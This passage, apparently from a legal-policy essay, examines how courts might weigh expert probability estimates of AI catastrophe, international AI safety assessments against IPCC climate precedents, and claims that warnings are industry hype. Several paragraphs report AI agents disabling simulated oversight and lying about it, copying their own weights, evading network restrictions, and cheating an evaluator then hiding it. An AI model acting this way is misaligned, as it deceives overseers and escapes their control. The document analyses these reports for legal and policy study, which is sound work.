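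Even in a legislative record, an unexplained number may carry little weight. In *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on indecent telephone messages. The government asked the justices to defer to Congress's judgment that only a ban would protect children. They refused because they found little in the record to support that judgment beyond "conclusory statements" by the bill's supporters. A court applying strict scrutiny could treat "more than 10 percent" the same way. *Joiner* would not forbid the legislature to consider the figure, but the objection in that case would still be a good reason to give the figure little weight.

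### Whether a personal probability is evidence

The best argument for accepting these estimates is that a legislature has to judge how likely a disaster is, and numbers make that judgment easier to examine. Two witnesses who both testify to a "serious risk" might mean 1 percent and 60 percent, and nobody would notice that they disagreed. Regulators already use expert judgment where data are scarce. In 2006 the Environmental Protection Agency published the results of structured interviews with 12 experts on how many deaths fine particles in the air cause. Each expert gave a range of probabilities and explained why.

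When experts explain their estimates, an opposing lawyer can test them. Bengio told Australia's ABC in 2023 that his 20 percent drew on a 50 percent chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a greater than 50 percent chance that AI or people would then turn it against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying these gives more than 25 percent, so a lawyer could ask what else he must have allowed for. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow, and he doubts that any single current method has better than even odds of keeping it under control. LeCun could dispute either factor, but multiplying one-third by one-half gives about 17 percent, which roughly fits Christiano's view that the risk at full speed is well above 10 percent.

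Growiec and Prettner provide another argument for using even rough estimates. In their economic model, a low probability of catastrophe justifies large spending on AI safety, so a government could act without knowing whether the risk is 2 percent or 20 percent. But they call the probabilities highly uncertain, and their main result can reverse if the benefits of extra wealth never level off. Their model also does not cover how much speech a state may restrict, and a court would still need a way to tell a well-founded small probability from an invented one.

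The strongest objection is that many of these numbers have no such reasoning behind them. Axios observed that inside an AI lab, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. If a witness could as easily have said 3 percent or 30 percent, the number makes the opinion look more precise than it is. Combining estimates does not help much when the experts' reasoning is incompatible. For example, LeCun's and Yampolskiy's figures average about 50 percent, an estimate that neither of them holds.

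The estimates are also not independent of one another. Based on his own view of the evidence, Hinton put the risk above 50 percent, but he lowered his estimate to 10 to 20 percent because other experts were less worried. If those experts raised their estimates because Hinton was worried, a legislature that counted all of them would count some opinions twice. Lists of p(doom) figures also leave out the many researchers who have never been willing to give one.

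The objection is convincing when a state offers a bare number as proof of danger under strict scrutiny. It is weaker under *Turner*, where the state can cite the number, along with incidents and test results, as one sign that its concern was reasonable. A legislative committee could make such testimony much more useful by asking each witness to define the event and period the estimate covers, state what safeguards it assumes, and explain what evidence would change it. The answers would take a few minutes of a hearing and give a reviewing court some reasoning to examine.

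## International scientific assessments of AI and the climate precedent

Two international assessments of AI review the evidence on whether people could lose control of AI systems. Both include extensive reasoning, but neither gives a probability for that outcome. A single researcher's p(doom) gives a court a number, often with little reasoning behind it.

A state defending an AI law would like judges to treat international scientific assessments of AI as they have treated reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Courts have relied on IPCC reports for well over a decade. But in most leading cases the governments had already accepted the science, so judges seldom had to resolve disputes about it.

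### How the International AI Safety Report is written

Governments asked for the International AI Safety Report at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio has chaired it from the start, and the second edition came out in February 2026. More than 30 people reviewed existing research and wrote the text (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Outside specialists commented on early drafts. An advisory panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of industry and civil society then commented on the full draft. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers decided which comments to accept.

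Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD nominated the members of the advisory panel. The nominees gave "technical feedback only", and no government had to approve the text. The document carries a disclaimer that its contents do not necessarily represent the views of the chair, the individual contributors or the governments that supported the work. A brief claiming that some thirty governments had endorsed its findings would therefore be wrong. China was among the nominating countries, but the United States was not. A state that described the document as a world consensus would have to explain that absence, although it has no bearing on the science.

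The report's contributors hold varied views on AI. Its senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as Thomas Dietterich, the critic of the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Another adviser, Arvind Narayanan, and one of the writers, Sayash Kapoor, have argued together that AI is best understood as a normal technology. Their involvement does not mean that they agree with every sentence, but it makes the report harder to dismiss as the work of one camp.

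### Loss of control in the 2026 edition

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. They report that some experts consider outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. Bengio and colleagues do not choose between these views and call loss of control "a risk with uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity".

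They cite six works for the first view and four for the second. Counting them, as Justice Breyer did in *Brown*, would be meaningless because the citations are only examples. Their explanation of the experts' disagreement is more useful to a judge. They trace it to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, whether it will tend to use its abilities against people's wishes, and where people will deploy it. A judge could ask opposing witnesses about each separately.

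Some of the evidence comes from laboratory tests. In one study, models that researchers had told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. In at least one test, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to a new server. Leading models can also sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which makes reassuring test results less reliable. Bengio and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the systems of the time could not cause a loss of control, because agents still failed on long tasks, lost track of their progress and could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves. They found too little evidence to determine whether this behavior would become more dangerous as systems improve.

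A developer would quote the conclusion that current systems pose no immediate risk of this kind. The state should respond that the report covers only evidence published before December 2025, when agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Justice O'Connor's objection to outdated evidence can therefore help a state as well as a challenger.

The 2026 edition could be more useful to California on cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and government-linked groups already use AI in their operations, and that in one competition an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. They are less definite about weapons. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, but it remains unclear how far practical obstacles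 would stop an attacker. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers all three subjects, but the evidence for them ranges from documented crimes to theory.

### The UN panel and the Hugging Face incident

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. The United States voted against appointing the members, although two of them are American.

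The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to document both scientific consensus and disagreement without prescribing policy. In its first report, published in July, the panel (2026) wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking", and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions. It warned that the gap between AI's abilities and people's means of managing the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The members affirmed a broad consensus on the contents, but none had to endorse every point.

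These findings mostly concern the lack of proof that AI is safe. Bengio likewise said in a statement accompanying the release that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Such a warning is unlikely to be enough for a law to survive strict scrutiny, as Utah found when it relied on the Surgeon General's advisory on social media.

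The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had stronger evidence by September, when it published a short study of a real incident. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No person directed the individual steps, according to the panel's web page summarizing the study, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

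Researchers had long warned that loss of control requires a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". This is probably the most valuable finding in either assessment for a court, because it concerns an event that other experts can investigate.

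Whether the incident was a loss of control depends on the definition. The International AI Safety Report applies the term only if control is impossible or extremely costly to regain, and people stopped OpenAI's agents. The UN panel's definition is broader and applies whenever people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. A lawyer who took the finding from one document and the definition from the other would mislead the court. Under SB 53, a model's evasion of control must also threaten harm on the scale set by the statute, and the Hugging Face breach fell far short of that scale.

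The panel did not predict a severe loss of control. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026), a critical article, quotes the panel's statement that "no reliable estimate of these outcomes' likelihood is available". The press release is more dramatic and includes the claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". A careful state would cite the study rather than the press release, and name the version, because the panel released the study unedited and plans to update it.

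Tucker and colleagues accept that the breach happened but reject the panel's explanation. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. The company, they say, gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced its rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They would hold companies liable for such conduct and avoid relying on contested claims about catastrophe. Salvaggio (2026) similarly objects in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design it. These critics would give a developer little support, because they want governments to hold AI companies to account even though they doubt the panel's theory of why the agents misbehaved.

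Bengio's several roles would give a developer a better argument. Two days after the panel released its study, he urged the UN Security Council to support licensing for frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He leads or co-leads both assessments, although neither recommends licensing and he was one author among many. Two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. Because of this overlap, a court should not treat the two documents as fully independent confirmation of each other.

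### How the IPCC reaches its findings

Scientific panels that advise governments have to be credible to scientists and acceptable to politicians. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Tony Oweke, presents the climate and biodiversity panels as evidence that a body can be both. The climate panel, the IPCC, manages this partly by involving governments much more closely than either AI assessment does.

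The IPCC, founded in 1988, has 195 member governments. Governments and observer organizations nominate scientists, who volunteer to review the published literature over several years. The IPCC conducts no research of its own. For the 2021 volume on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 works and responded to about 78,000 comments from experts and governments.

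Delegates from the member governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The scientists attend and can reject wording that the underlying chapters do not support. Governments can still weaken a summary by leaving things out, as they did in 2014 when they removed figures that compared emissions from richer and poorer groups of countries. But a government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dispute it later in court.

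IPCC reports use defined terms for uncertainty. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90 percent, "likely" at least 66 percent, and "exceptionally unlikely" no more than 1 percent. A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, reflects the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree about it. Readers can therefore see how a finding strengthens from one report to the next. In 2001 the IPCC considered it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming, and in 2007 very likely. In 2013 the panel considered it extremely likely that human influence was the main cause, and in 2021 it concluded that human influence had unequivocally warmed the planet.

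| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Scientists nominated by governments and observer organizations | A writing team led by the chair | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly |
| Role of governments | Approve the summary line by line | Nominate advisers, who comment on a draft | Appoint the members, but do not review their findings |
| Expression of uncertainty | Defined scales for likelihood and confidence | Describes the disagreement in words | Describes the disagreement in words |
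| Main conclusion on the danger | Human influence has unequivocally warmed the planet | Loss of control has an uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity | No reliable estimate of the likelihood exists |

The AI assessments could use the IPCC's confidence scale without also requiring government approval. They might assign high confidence to the finding that agents sometimes violate instructions and low confidence to any claim about extinction. A judge would then know which findings the assessments rated as well supported, even if they still gave no probability for the worst outcomes.

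### Climate science in court

| Case | Was the science contested? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) | Hardly. The agency accepted that emissions cause warming but stressed the remaining uncertainty | The agency had to reconsider its refusal to regulate |
| *Urgenda* (Netherlands, 2019) | No. The dispute was about how much the state had to do | The state had to cut emissions |
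| *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA* (2012) | Yes, by industry groups and some states | The agency's finding of danger survived |
| *Held v. Montana* (2024) | Not seriously at trial | The state law was unconstitutional |
| International Court of Justice (2025) | No. The participants broadly accepted the IPCC's reports | An advisory opinion that states have legal duties to protect the climate |

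In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, states, cities and organizations wanted EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to regulate vehicle pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". EPA had refused, citing scientific uncertainty among other reasons. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the act and that EPA could not decline to act merely because some uncertainty remained. If the uncertainty was too profound for a reasoned judgment, EPA had to say so. The Court did not decide whether greenhouse gases endanger public health or welfare. It called the harms of climate change "serious and well recognized", but EPA had not disputed that human emissions contribute to warming.

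EPA answered the question in 2009 with its endangerment finding, which concluded that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. Industry groups and several states challenged the finding in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. This time they attacked the science, arguing that the evidence was too uncertain and that EPA had handed its judgment to the IPCC and other bodies by relying on their assessments. In *Coalition for Responsible Regulation*, three judges unanimously rejected both arguments. They wrote that EPA had used the assessments as evidence and did not have to "re-prove the existence of the atom" whenever it approached a scientific question.

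The challengers also objected that the agency had never said how large a risk amounts to endangerment. The judges replied that the act required no precise number, because danger depends on both the probability of a harm and its severity, so a small chance of a very great harm can count. This passage would be the most helpful one in the climate cases for an AI agency with similar statutory language, since the agency could find a danger without choosing between a 0.4 percent and a 3 percent chance of extinction. But the court was interpreting an act of Congress, not the Constitution, and it gave the agency's scientific judgments especially high deference.

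In *Held v. Montana*, sixteen young people challenged a state law that barred agencies from considering greenhouse gases in environmental reviews of projects. They sued under the Montana constitution, which guarantees a right to a clean and healthful environment. Their experts explained climate science at a trial in 2023. Montana had planned to call the climatologist Judith Curry but did not. The trial judge struck down the law, and the Montana Supreme Court affirmed 6–1 in December 2024, applying strict scrutiny and observing that the evidence of harm to Montana's environment was undisputed. Courts applying strict scrutiny therefore do not always have to resolve conflicting science, but in this case the science supported the challengers and the state had given up its chance to contest it.

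In *Urgenda*, the Dutch government accepted the IPCC's account of the danger and disputed only whether a court could order a particular reduction. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order to cut emissions by at least 25 percent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020, the lower end of a range for developed countries in the IPCC's 2007 assessment. The International Court of Justice also relied mainly on IPCC reports for its non-binding 2025 opinion. Its judges had met privately with IPCC scientists before the hearings, and the participating states broadly agreed that the reports were the best available science.

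*Coalition for Responsible Regulation* is the only case in which a court had to rule on a determined attack on the science, and the court deferred to an expert agency. A developer that challenges an AI law will probably contest the science from the first filing. It could quote the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel on how much experts disagree, whereas the industry groups in the 2012 case had no comparable passage from the IPCC.

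### The repeal of the endangerment finding

In 2025 the US government began to dispute the science itself. The Energy Department asked five researchers known for doubting mainstream views, including Curry, to write a critical review of climate science. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that the warming does less economic damage than most people believe. In July 2025 the EPA cited a draft of their report when it proposed to repeal the endangerment finding. More than 85 scientists published a detailed rebuttal of the report. The National Academies reviewed the evidence that September and called the harm from human-caused greenhouse gases "beyond scientific dispute".

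EPA completed the repeal in February 2026 but no longer relied on the dissenting report. It argued mainly that the Clean Air Act does not authorize it to regulate vehicle emissions to address global climate change, and that doing so would be futile anyway. This approach makes legal sense because it avoids contradicting EPA's earlier factual findings, which would require a more detailed justification under *FCC v. Fox*. However, since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts decide what a statute means without deferring to the agency.

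The first suit against the repeal reached the D.C. Circuit on February 18, and dozens more challengers joined over the next few weeks. *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026) reports that in April the court set deadlines for preliminary motions and postponed the main briefs until it had ruled on them. On July 29 about 20 states, along with cities and environmental groups, asked the court to pause the case for 30 days. They objected that EPA had replaced the dissenting report with a new analysis of futility, using methods and data it had not previously disclosed. In their motion, quoted in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), they added that a federal court had found that the Energy Department's group violated transparency laws. Menton supports the repeal and thinks the challengers are stalling. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Watts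 Up With That?, 2026), a post on a blog that opposes most climate regulation, reports that by mid-August the court had still not scheduled briefs on the main questions.

A court may therefore uphold or strike down the repeal of the finding without ruling on climate science. The repeal still shows how an administration can quickly produce an official dissent by choosing researchers who already hold the views it wants. A federal department could do the same for AI with less effort, because the existing assessments already record serious disagreement. An official skeptical report would not by itself make a state's concern unreasonable under *Turner*. It could do more to weaken the legal defense of a required warning, as regulators' doubts did in the glyphosate case.

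A judge should care less about the authors' status than about whether other researchers could examine and answer their work. The National Academies' response carried weight because it addressed the evidence. A state facing a federal report that dismissed AI risk could ask independent researchers to respond in the same way, and could add the incidents the report left out.

### The judges' manual

Scientific assessments can also reach judges through the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*. Its fourth edition, published at the end of 2025, included a new chapter on climate science. Republican state attorneys general complained that the chapter was biased, and in February 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, removed it from its version of the manual. The National Academies kept the chapter online.

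The criticism continued, and in June Watts Up With That?'s *A Quiet Rewrite That Could Shape a Thousand Climate Cases* (2026) reported that 23 state attorneys general had written to the administrative office of the federal courts. In August, the National Academy of Sciences withdrew the chapter, which President Trump and other Republicans had called biased against fossil fuel companies, according to Mogensen's *Top U.S. science advisory body removes climate chapter from judge's manual*. The academy will also review how the chapter came about, according to Law360's *Nat'l Science Org To Review Judiciary's Nixed Climate Chapter*.

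By the fall, the argument had moved from climate science to science in general. Watts Up With That?'s *Manual for judges saying "How Science Works" is very wrong* (2026) called for the removal of a chapter on scientific method. Tryon (2026), in *Courts need to remove climate-activist thumb from the scales of justice*, objected that the manual treats broad consensus as the highest level of certainty in science. The objection has some force, since a consensus can be wrong, as Justice Gorsuch emphasized in *Chiles*. But judges who cannot evaluate the research themselves have few better guides, and without the consensus they would have to rely on whichever expert was more persuasive in court.

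The manual is not binding, so removing a chapter changes no legal precedent. But the removal shows that even a neutral-looking summary for judges can become a political target, and a chapter on catastrophic AI risk would be an easy one. The AI assessments are less exposed to Tryon's particular objection because they do not claim a consensus that catastrophe is coming.

### Measured warming and predicted catastrophe

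The IPCC's central finding is that human emissions caused the warming that thermometers have recorded. Researchers run climate simulations with and without those emissions, and only the simulations that include them match the record. The physics behind the simulations dates from the nineteenth century. Researchers cannot test forecasts of human extinction by AI in the same way, because there are no past cases to compare them with.

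Some trends in AI are measurable, however. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that, in one test, AI agents' success rate at reproducing known security flaws in real software rose from 22.6 percent to 83.1 percent in about a year. A state could project that trend forward, as Congress projected the decline of broadcasting in the law at issue in *Turner*. Inferring damage from test scores is harder to justify. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which results before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be after release. The same skill also helps defenders find and repair flaws. The analogy with measured warming is therefore fairly good for AI's abilities, weaker for a billion-dollar cyberattack, and poor for extinction.

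Some climate forecasts are also more like the worst predictions about AI. In 2021 the IPCC wrote that a sea-level rise approaching two meters by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high, because scientists do not understand well enough how ice sheets collapse. It gave this statement low confidence. A state could fairly compare that passage with the treatment of loss of control in the AI assessments, since in both cases experts know of a way a disaster could happen but cannot say how likely it is. The comparison would give the state only limited support, however, because the climate cases did not depend on the two-meter forecast and the courts had far stronger evidence of ordinary harm.

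The AI assessments and the IPCC reports support different kinds of findings. A legislature could cite the AI assessments to show that qualified experts seriously disagree about catastrophe and that agents have already broken out of their restrictions. That would satisfy the reasoning in *Gonzales*, and it would help the state as the European medical reviews helped Tennessee in *Skrmetti*. But a state that cited the assessments as a finding that catastrophe is likely would be misrepresenting them, and a developer challenging the law could prove it by quoting the paragraph that follows the cited passage.

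### Agencies and legislatures

The EPA climate cases also concerned a different kind of decision. Congress had already set the threshold for regulation when it wrote "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" into the Clean Air Act. EPA then had to apply that test, publish its evidence, respond to public comments and explain its conclusion. The D.C. Circuit checked whether the agency had done so reasonably. No one in *Massachusetts v. EPA* or *Coalition for Responsible Regulation* claimed that limits on exhaust gases violated freedom of speech.

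Unlike an agency, a state legislature does not have to answer comments or explain why it believed one scientist over another, and it can set its own threshold of danger. But when its law restricts speech, the Constitution also sets a threshold, which the legislature cannot lower. A court would be applying the wrong test if it relied on *Coalition for Responsible Regulation* to uphold a content-based limit on what AI models may output.

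The climate cases would fit much better if Congress gave a federal agency power over frontier models. The statute could tell the agency to act when a model may reasonably be anticipated to endanger the public. The agency could then rely on the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel as EPA relied on the IPCC, if it explained how it had handled the disagreements they record. A developer could still raise the First Amendment against an order that restricted speech. To challenge an order to secure a model's weights, the developer would probably have to show that the agency had been unreasonable, which is much harder than showing that experts disagree. Unlike a statute, the agency's finding could be reversed by a later administration without a vote in Congress, as EPA's was in February.

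## The claim that warnings of catastrophe are industry hype

Many of the best-known warnings about AI come from people who build it. A developer challenging an AI law could therefore argue that the legislature had mistaken the industry's publicity for evidence. President Trump went further on September 14, 2026, when he posted that AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax and that efforts to limit the technology were part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026).

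People who call the warnings hype may mean that the warnings advertise the product, help companies get rules that shut out rivals, distract from harms AI already causes, or are sincere but wrong. Only the last claim is about the danger itself. The others are about motives, and an executive with bad motives may still be right about the danger.

### Whether the warnings advertise AI

A machine that could overpower humanity would have to be extremely capable, so warning of one can make a company's technology look more impressive to investors. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that predictions of doom and promises of abundance both exaggerate what the technology can do. The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* accuses OpenAI of using doomsday scenarios to build its brand.

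Some of the warnings came before the products. Elon Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in October 2014, and Sam Altman described superhuman AI as the greatest threat to humanity in February 2015, ten months before the two men helped found OpenAI. Neither had a chatbot to sell at the time, which suggests that their fear was originally sincere, but it does not explain why they kept repeating the warnings once they had customers.

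If the warnings are meant as advertising, they have recently worked badly. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Musk echoed him. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reported that the growing alarm caused stocks to fall. Investors may have been reacting to recent hacks by AI agents or to the prospect of regulation, so the fall is only weak evidence about motives. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* describes the founders as baffled that people believed them.

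If commercial interest produced the warnings, researchers in industry should report more danger than those in universities. In the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, the median estimated probability of extremely bad outcomes was 5 percent in both groups. The answers were anonymous and could not promote anyone's company, so the result is good evidence that belief in the risk does not depend on working for an AI company. It is little evidence about chief executives, because hardly any of the participants can have been one.

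The University College London survey found a difference between industry and academic researchers on a question with money at stake. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, 25 percent of industry researchers thought companies should be free to train on any publicly available data, compared with 20 percent of the British public. Academic researchers' views were similar to the public's. The survey did not compare these groups on extinction risk. It also found that researchers who thought human-level AI was inevitable were more likely to favor fast development and to see more benefits than risks. This suggests that an executive who only wanted to persuade people of AI's power could do so without frightening them.

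### Whether the warnings win favorable rules

In a 2023 essay, the investor Marc Andreessen accused AI companies of regulatory capture, which means obtaining rules that serve their own interests. He borrowed an economist's comparison with Prohibition, when Baptists campaigned against alcohol out of conviction and bootleggers profited from the ban. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who also runs an investment fund, said the same year that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI.

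David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". According to Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026), Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested in September 2026 that the latest alarm was a "psyop", which they linked to the coming elections and to competition from open-source models.

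Trump's own argument undercuts this theory. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If the rules would bankrupt the companies, they can hardly be seeking them for profit. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that Trump has since expressed openness to more guardrails.

The companies' lobbying gives the capture theory only limited support. In 2023 Altman suggested to the Senate that a new agency license the most capable models, and a large company could afford licensing more easily than a small one. But a year later OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed binding duties on them. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen's firm backed a political group with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation.

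Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but the law's heaviest duties fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors and mostly spare newcomers. Regulatory capture would be a more serious concern with a licensing law or a limit on publishing model weights, because either could hurt developers that give their models away.

Lobbying against binding rules raises a different suspicion, that executives want to look responsible without accepting duties. Musk signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in training powerful models and launched his own AI company within months. An executive can reply that a company that stopped alone would lose the market to less careful rivals, and that only a rule for everyone would prevent that. This reply is reasonable if the company supports such a rule when a legislature proposes one, but much less so if the company opposes it.

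Proof of regulatory capture would not necessarily invalidate a law. The Supreme Court upheld the must-carry law in *Turner*, although broadcasters had lobbied for it and gained thousands of cable channels from it. Under strict scrutiny, however, a developer could use evidence of lobbying to argue that an exemption served business interests rather than public safety.

### Distraction and honest error

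The distraction argument is common among researchers and advocates who work on discrimination, surveillance and deepfakes. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, notes that politicians were discussing such problems in 2023, during negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. He argues that executives made those problems look small by talking about the end of civilization, and could then present themselves as the only people able to control their creations. He doubts that they planned this together and thinks they more likely saw how well the story worked.

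His evidence is mainly a sequence of events. The president of the European Commission repeated the extinction warning in September 2023 and within months was pushing to weaken the AI Act. She could have had other reasons, including pressure from European companies. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the psychological part of the argument in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Reading about existential risks made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms.

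The experiments cannot show whether attention to catastrophic risk takes a legislature's limited time away from other problems. California's record is some evidence that it need not, because the legislature that passed SB 53 also passed laws on training data and on warnings for young social media users. In any case, a developer would gain little from the distraction argument, since the people who make it usually want more regulation of AI companies.

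Other critics think the warnings are sincere but wrong. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy slowly, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it by ordinary means. Yann LeCun, who has expressed "zero concerns" about extinction, also relies on a technical opinion about what current systems can do. A court has to assess these arguments on the evidence, and knowing the experts' financial interests will not help it much.

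### Professors, departing staff and rival investors

Some of the people who share the executives' concern have much less to gain from it. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are university professors who often pair their warnings with demands that the companies dislike. Their agreement is difficult to explain as marketing, though it does not prove that the danger is real.

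Employees who resign to warn the public may give up a great deal. Jacob Coxon left his job at Anthropic before posting his warning in September 2026. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let former employees keep such shares.

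People who left AI companies in 2026 gave different warnings. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February and wrote in a letter that the world was "in peril" from several connected crises as well as AI. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week because she feared that advertising in ChatGPT would lead the company to manipulate its users. A brief that counted both as witnesses to extinction risk would misrepresent them. Resigning shows that a person was serious, but the colleagues who stayed may have seen the same evidence and reached a different conclusion.

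People who dismiss the danger have interests too.

| Person | Opinion of the danger | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | A 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" | Runs Anthropic, which has filed to sell shares to the public |
| Elon Musk | AI could lead to "civilization destruction" | Runs a competitor of OpenAI |
| Yoshua Bengio | A serious risk of catastrophe | Founded a nonprofit that relies on donations for AI safety research |
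| David Sacks | The panic is manufactured | Venture capitalist |
| Marc Andreessen | AI will not kill people | Invests in AI companies |
| Yann LeCun | "Zero concerns" about extinction | Founded a company developing an alternative to language models |

Legislators who ignored everyone with a stake would have few knowledgeable witnesses left, but the size of the stake matters. A professor who depends on grants has a smaller stake in a particular law than an investor whose companies would have to obey it.

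### How courts treat interested witnesses

English and American courts once barred anyone with a financial interest in a case from testifying, including the parties. They abandoned that rule during the nineteenth century because it excluded the people who knew most. Today a witness's bias normally affects how much weight the testimony deserves, not whether a jury may hear it. In *United States v. Abel* (1984), the Supreme Court held that bias is almost always relevant, and let prosecutors show that a defense witness belonged to the same secret prison gang as the defendant.

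The U.S. Supreme Court took a similar approach to legislative records in *Turner*. Justice O'Connor objected that the majority relied on evidence given to Congress by broadcasters, who stood to gain from the law and were defending it in court. The majority answered that legislatures naturally hear from the people whom a law will affect most. The cable companies had lobbied too, and Ted Turner had testified. The majority added that "verifiable information and citation to independent sources" supported much of the broadcasters' testimony.

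That last point should matter most for AI. When an executive testifies that a model helped novices complete laboratory tasks and supplies the test results, other scientists can check the claim whatever the executive's motives. Nobody can check a bare statement that the risk is 25 percent, so the court has little to rely on except the speaker's credibility. A legislature could protect its record by asking witnesses with a stake in the outcome for their data and having independent researchers examine it.

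Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI shows how one trial judge handled these problems. Musk claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, while Altman accused him of trying to hobble a competitor. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) let OpenAI question Musk about his own AI company because his "credibility and potential financial incentives" were directly at issue. She later pointed out to the lawyers that Musk was building the same kind of technology "despite these risks", according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*.

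Musk's lawyers hired Russell as an expert witness at $5,000 an hour. OpenAI asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to exclude him and called him a "prominent AI doomer", although Altman and Russell had signed the same 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The judge found Russell qualified and let him testify that AI is powerful, that it poses substantial risks without further work on control, and that companies have strong incentives to pursue it anyway.

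The judge excluded Russell's opinion that the risks could become catastrophic. According to Local News Matters, OpenAI's lawyer had attacked a figure of 1 to 3 percent a year over ten years, which compounds to 10 to 26 percent. Musk's side replied that Russell cited industry leaders' estimates only to support his view that the risk existed. The judge ruled that an expert may not simply pass on other people's unsupported probabilities, and that these could unfairly prejudice the jury. OpenAI thus kept the jury from hearing the kind of number that AI executives regularly give in public. The ruling did not depend on bias, so a state that calls an independent professor will face the same problem unless the professor can explain how the number was reached.

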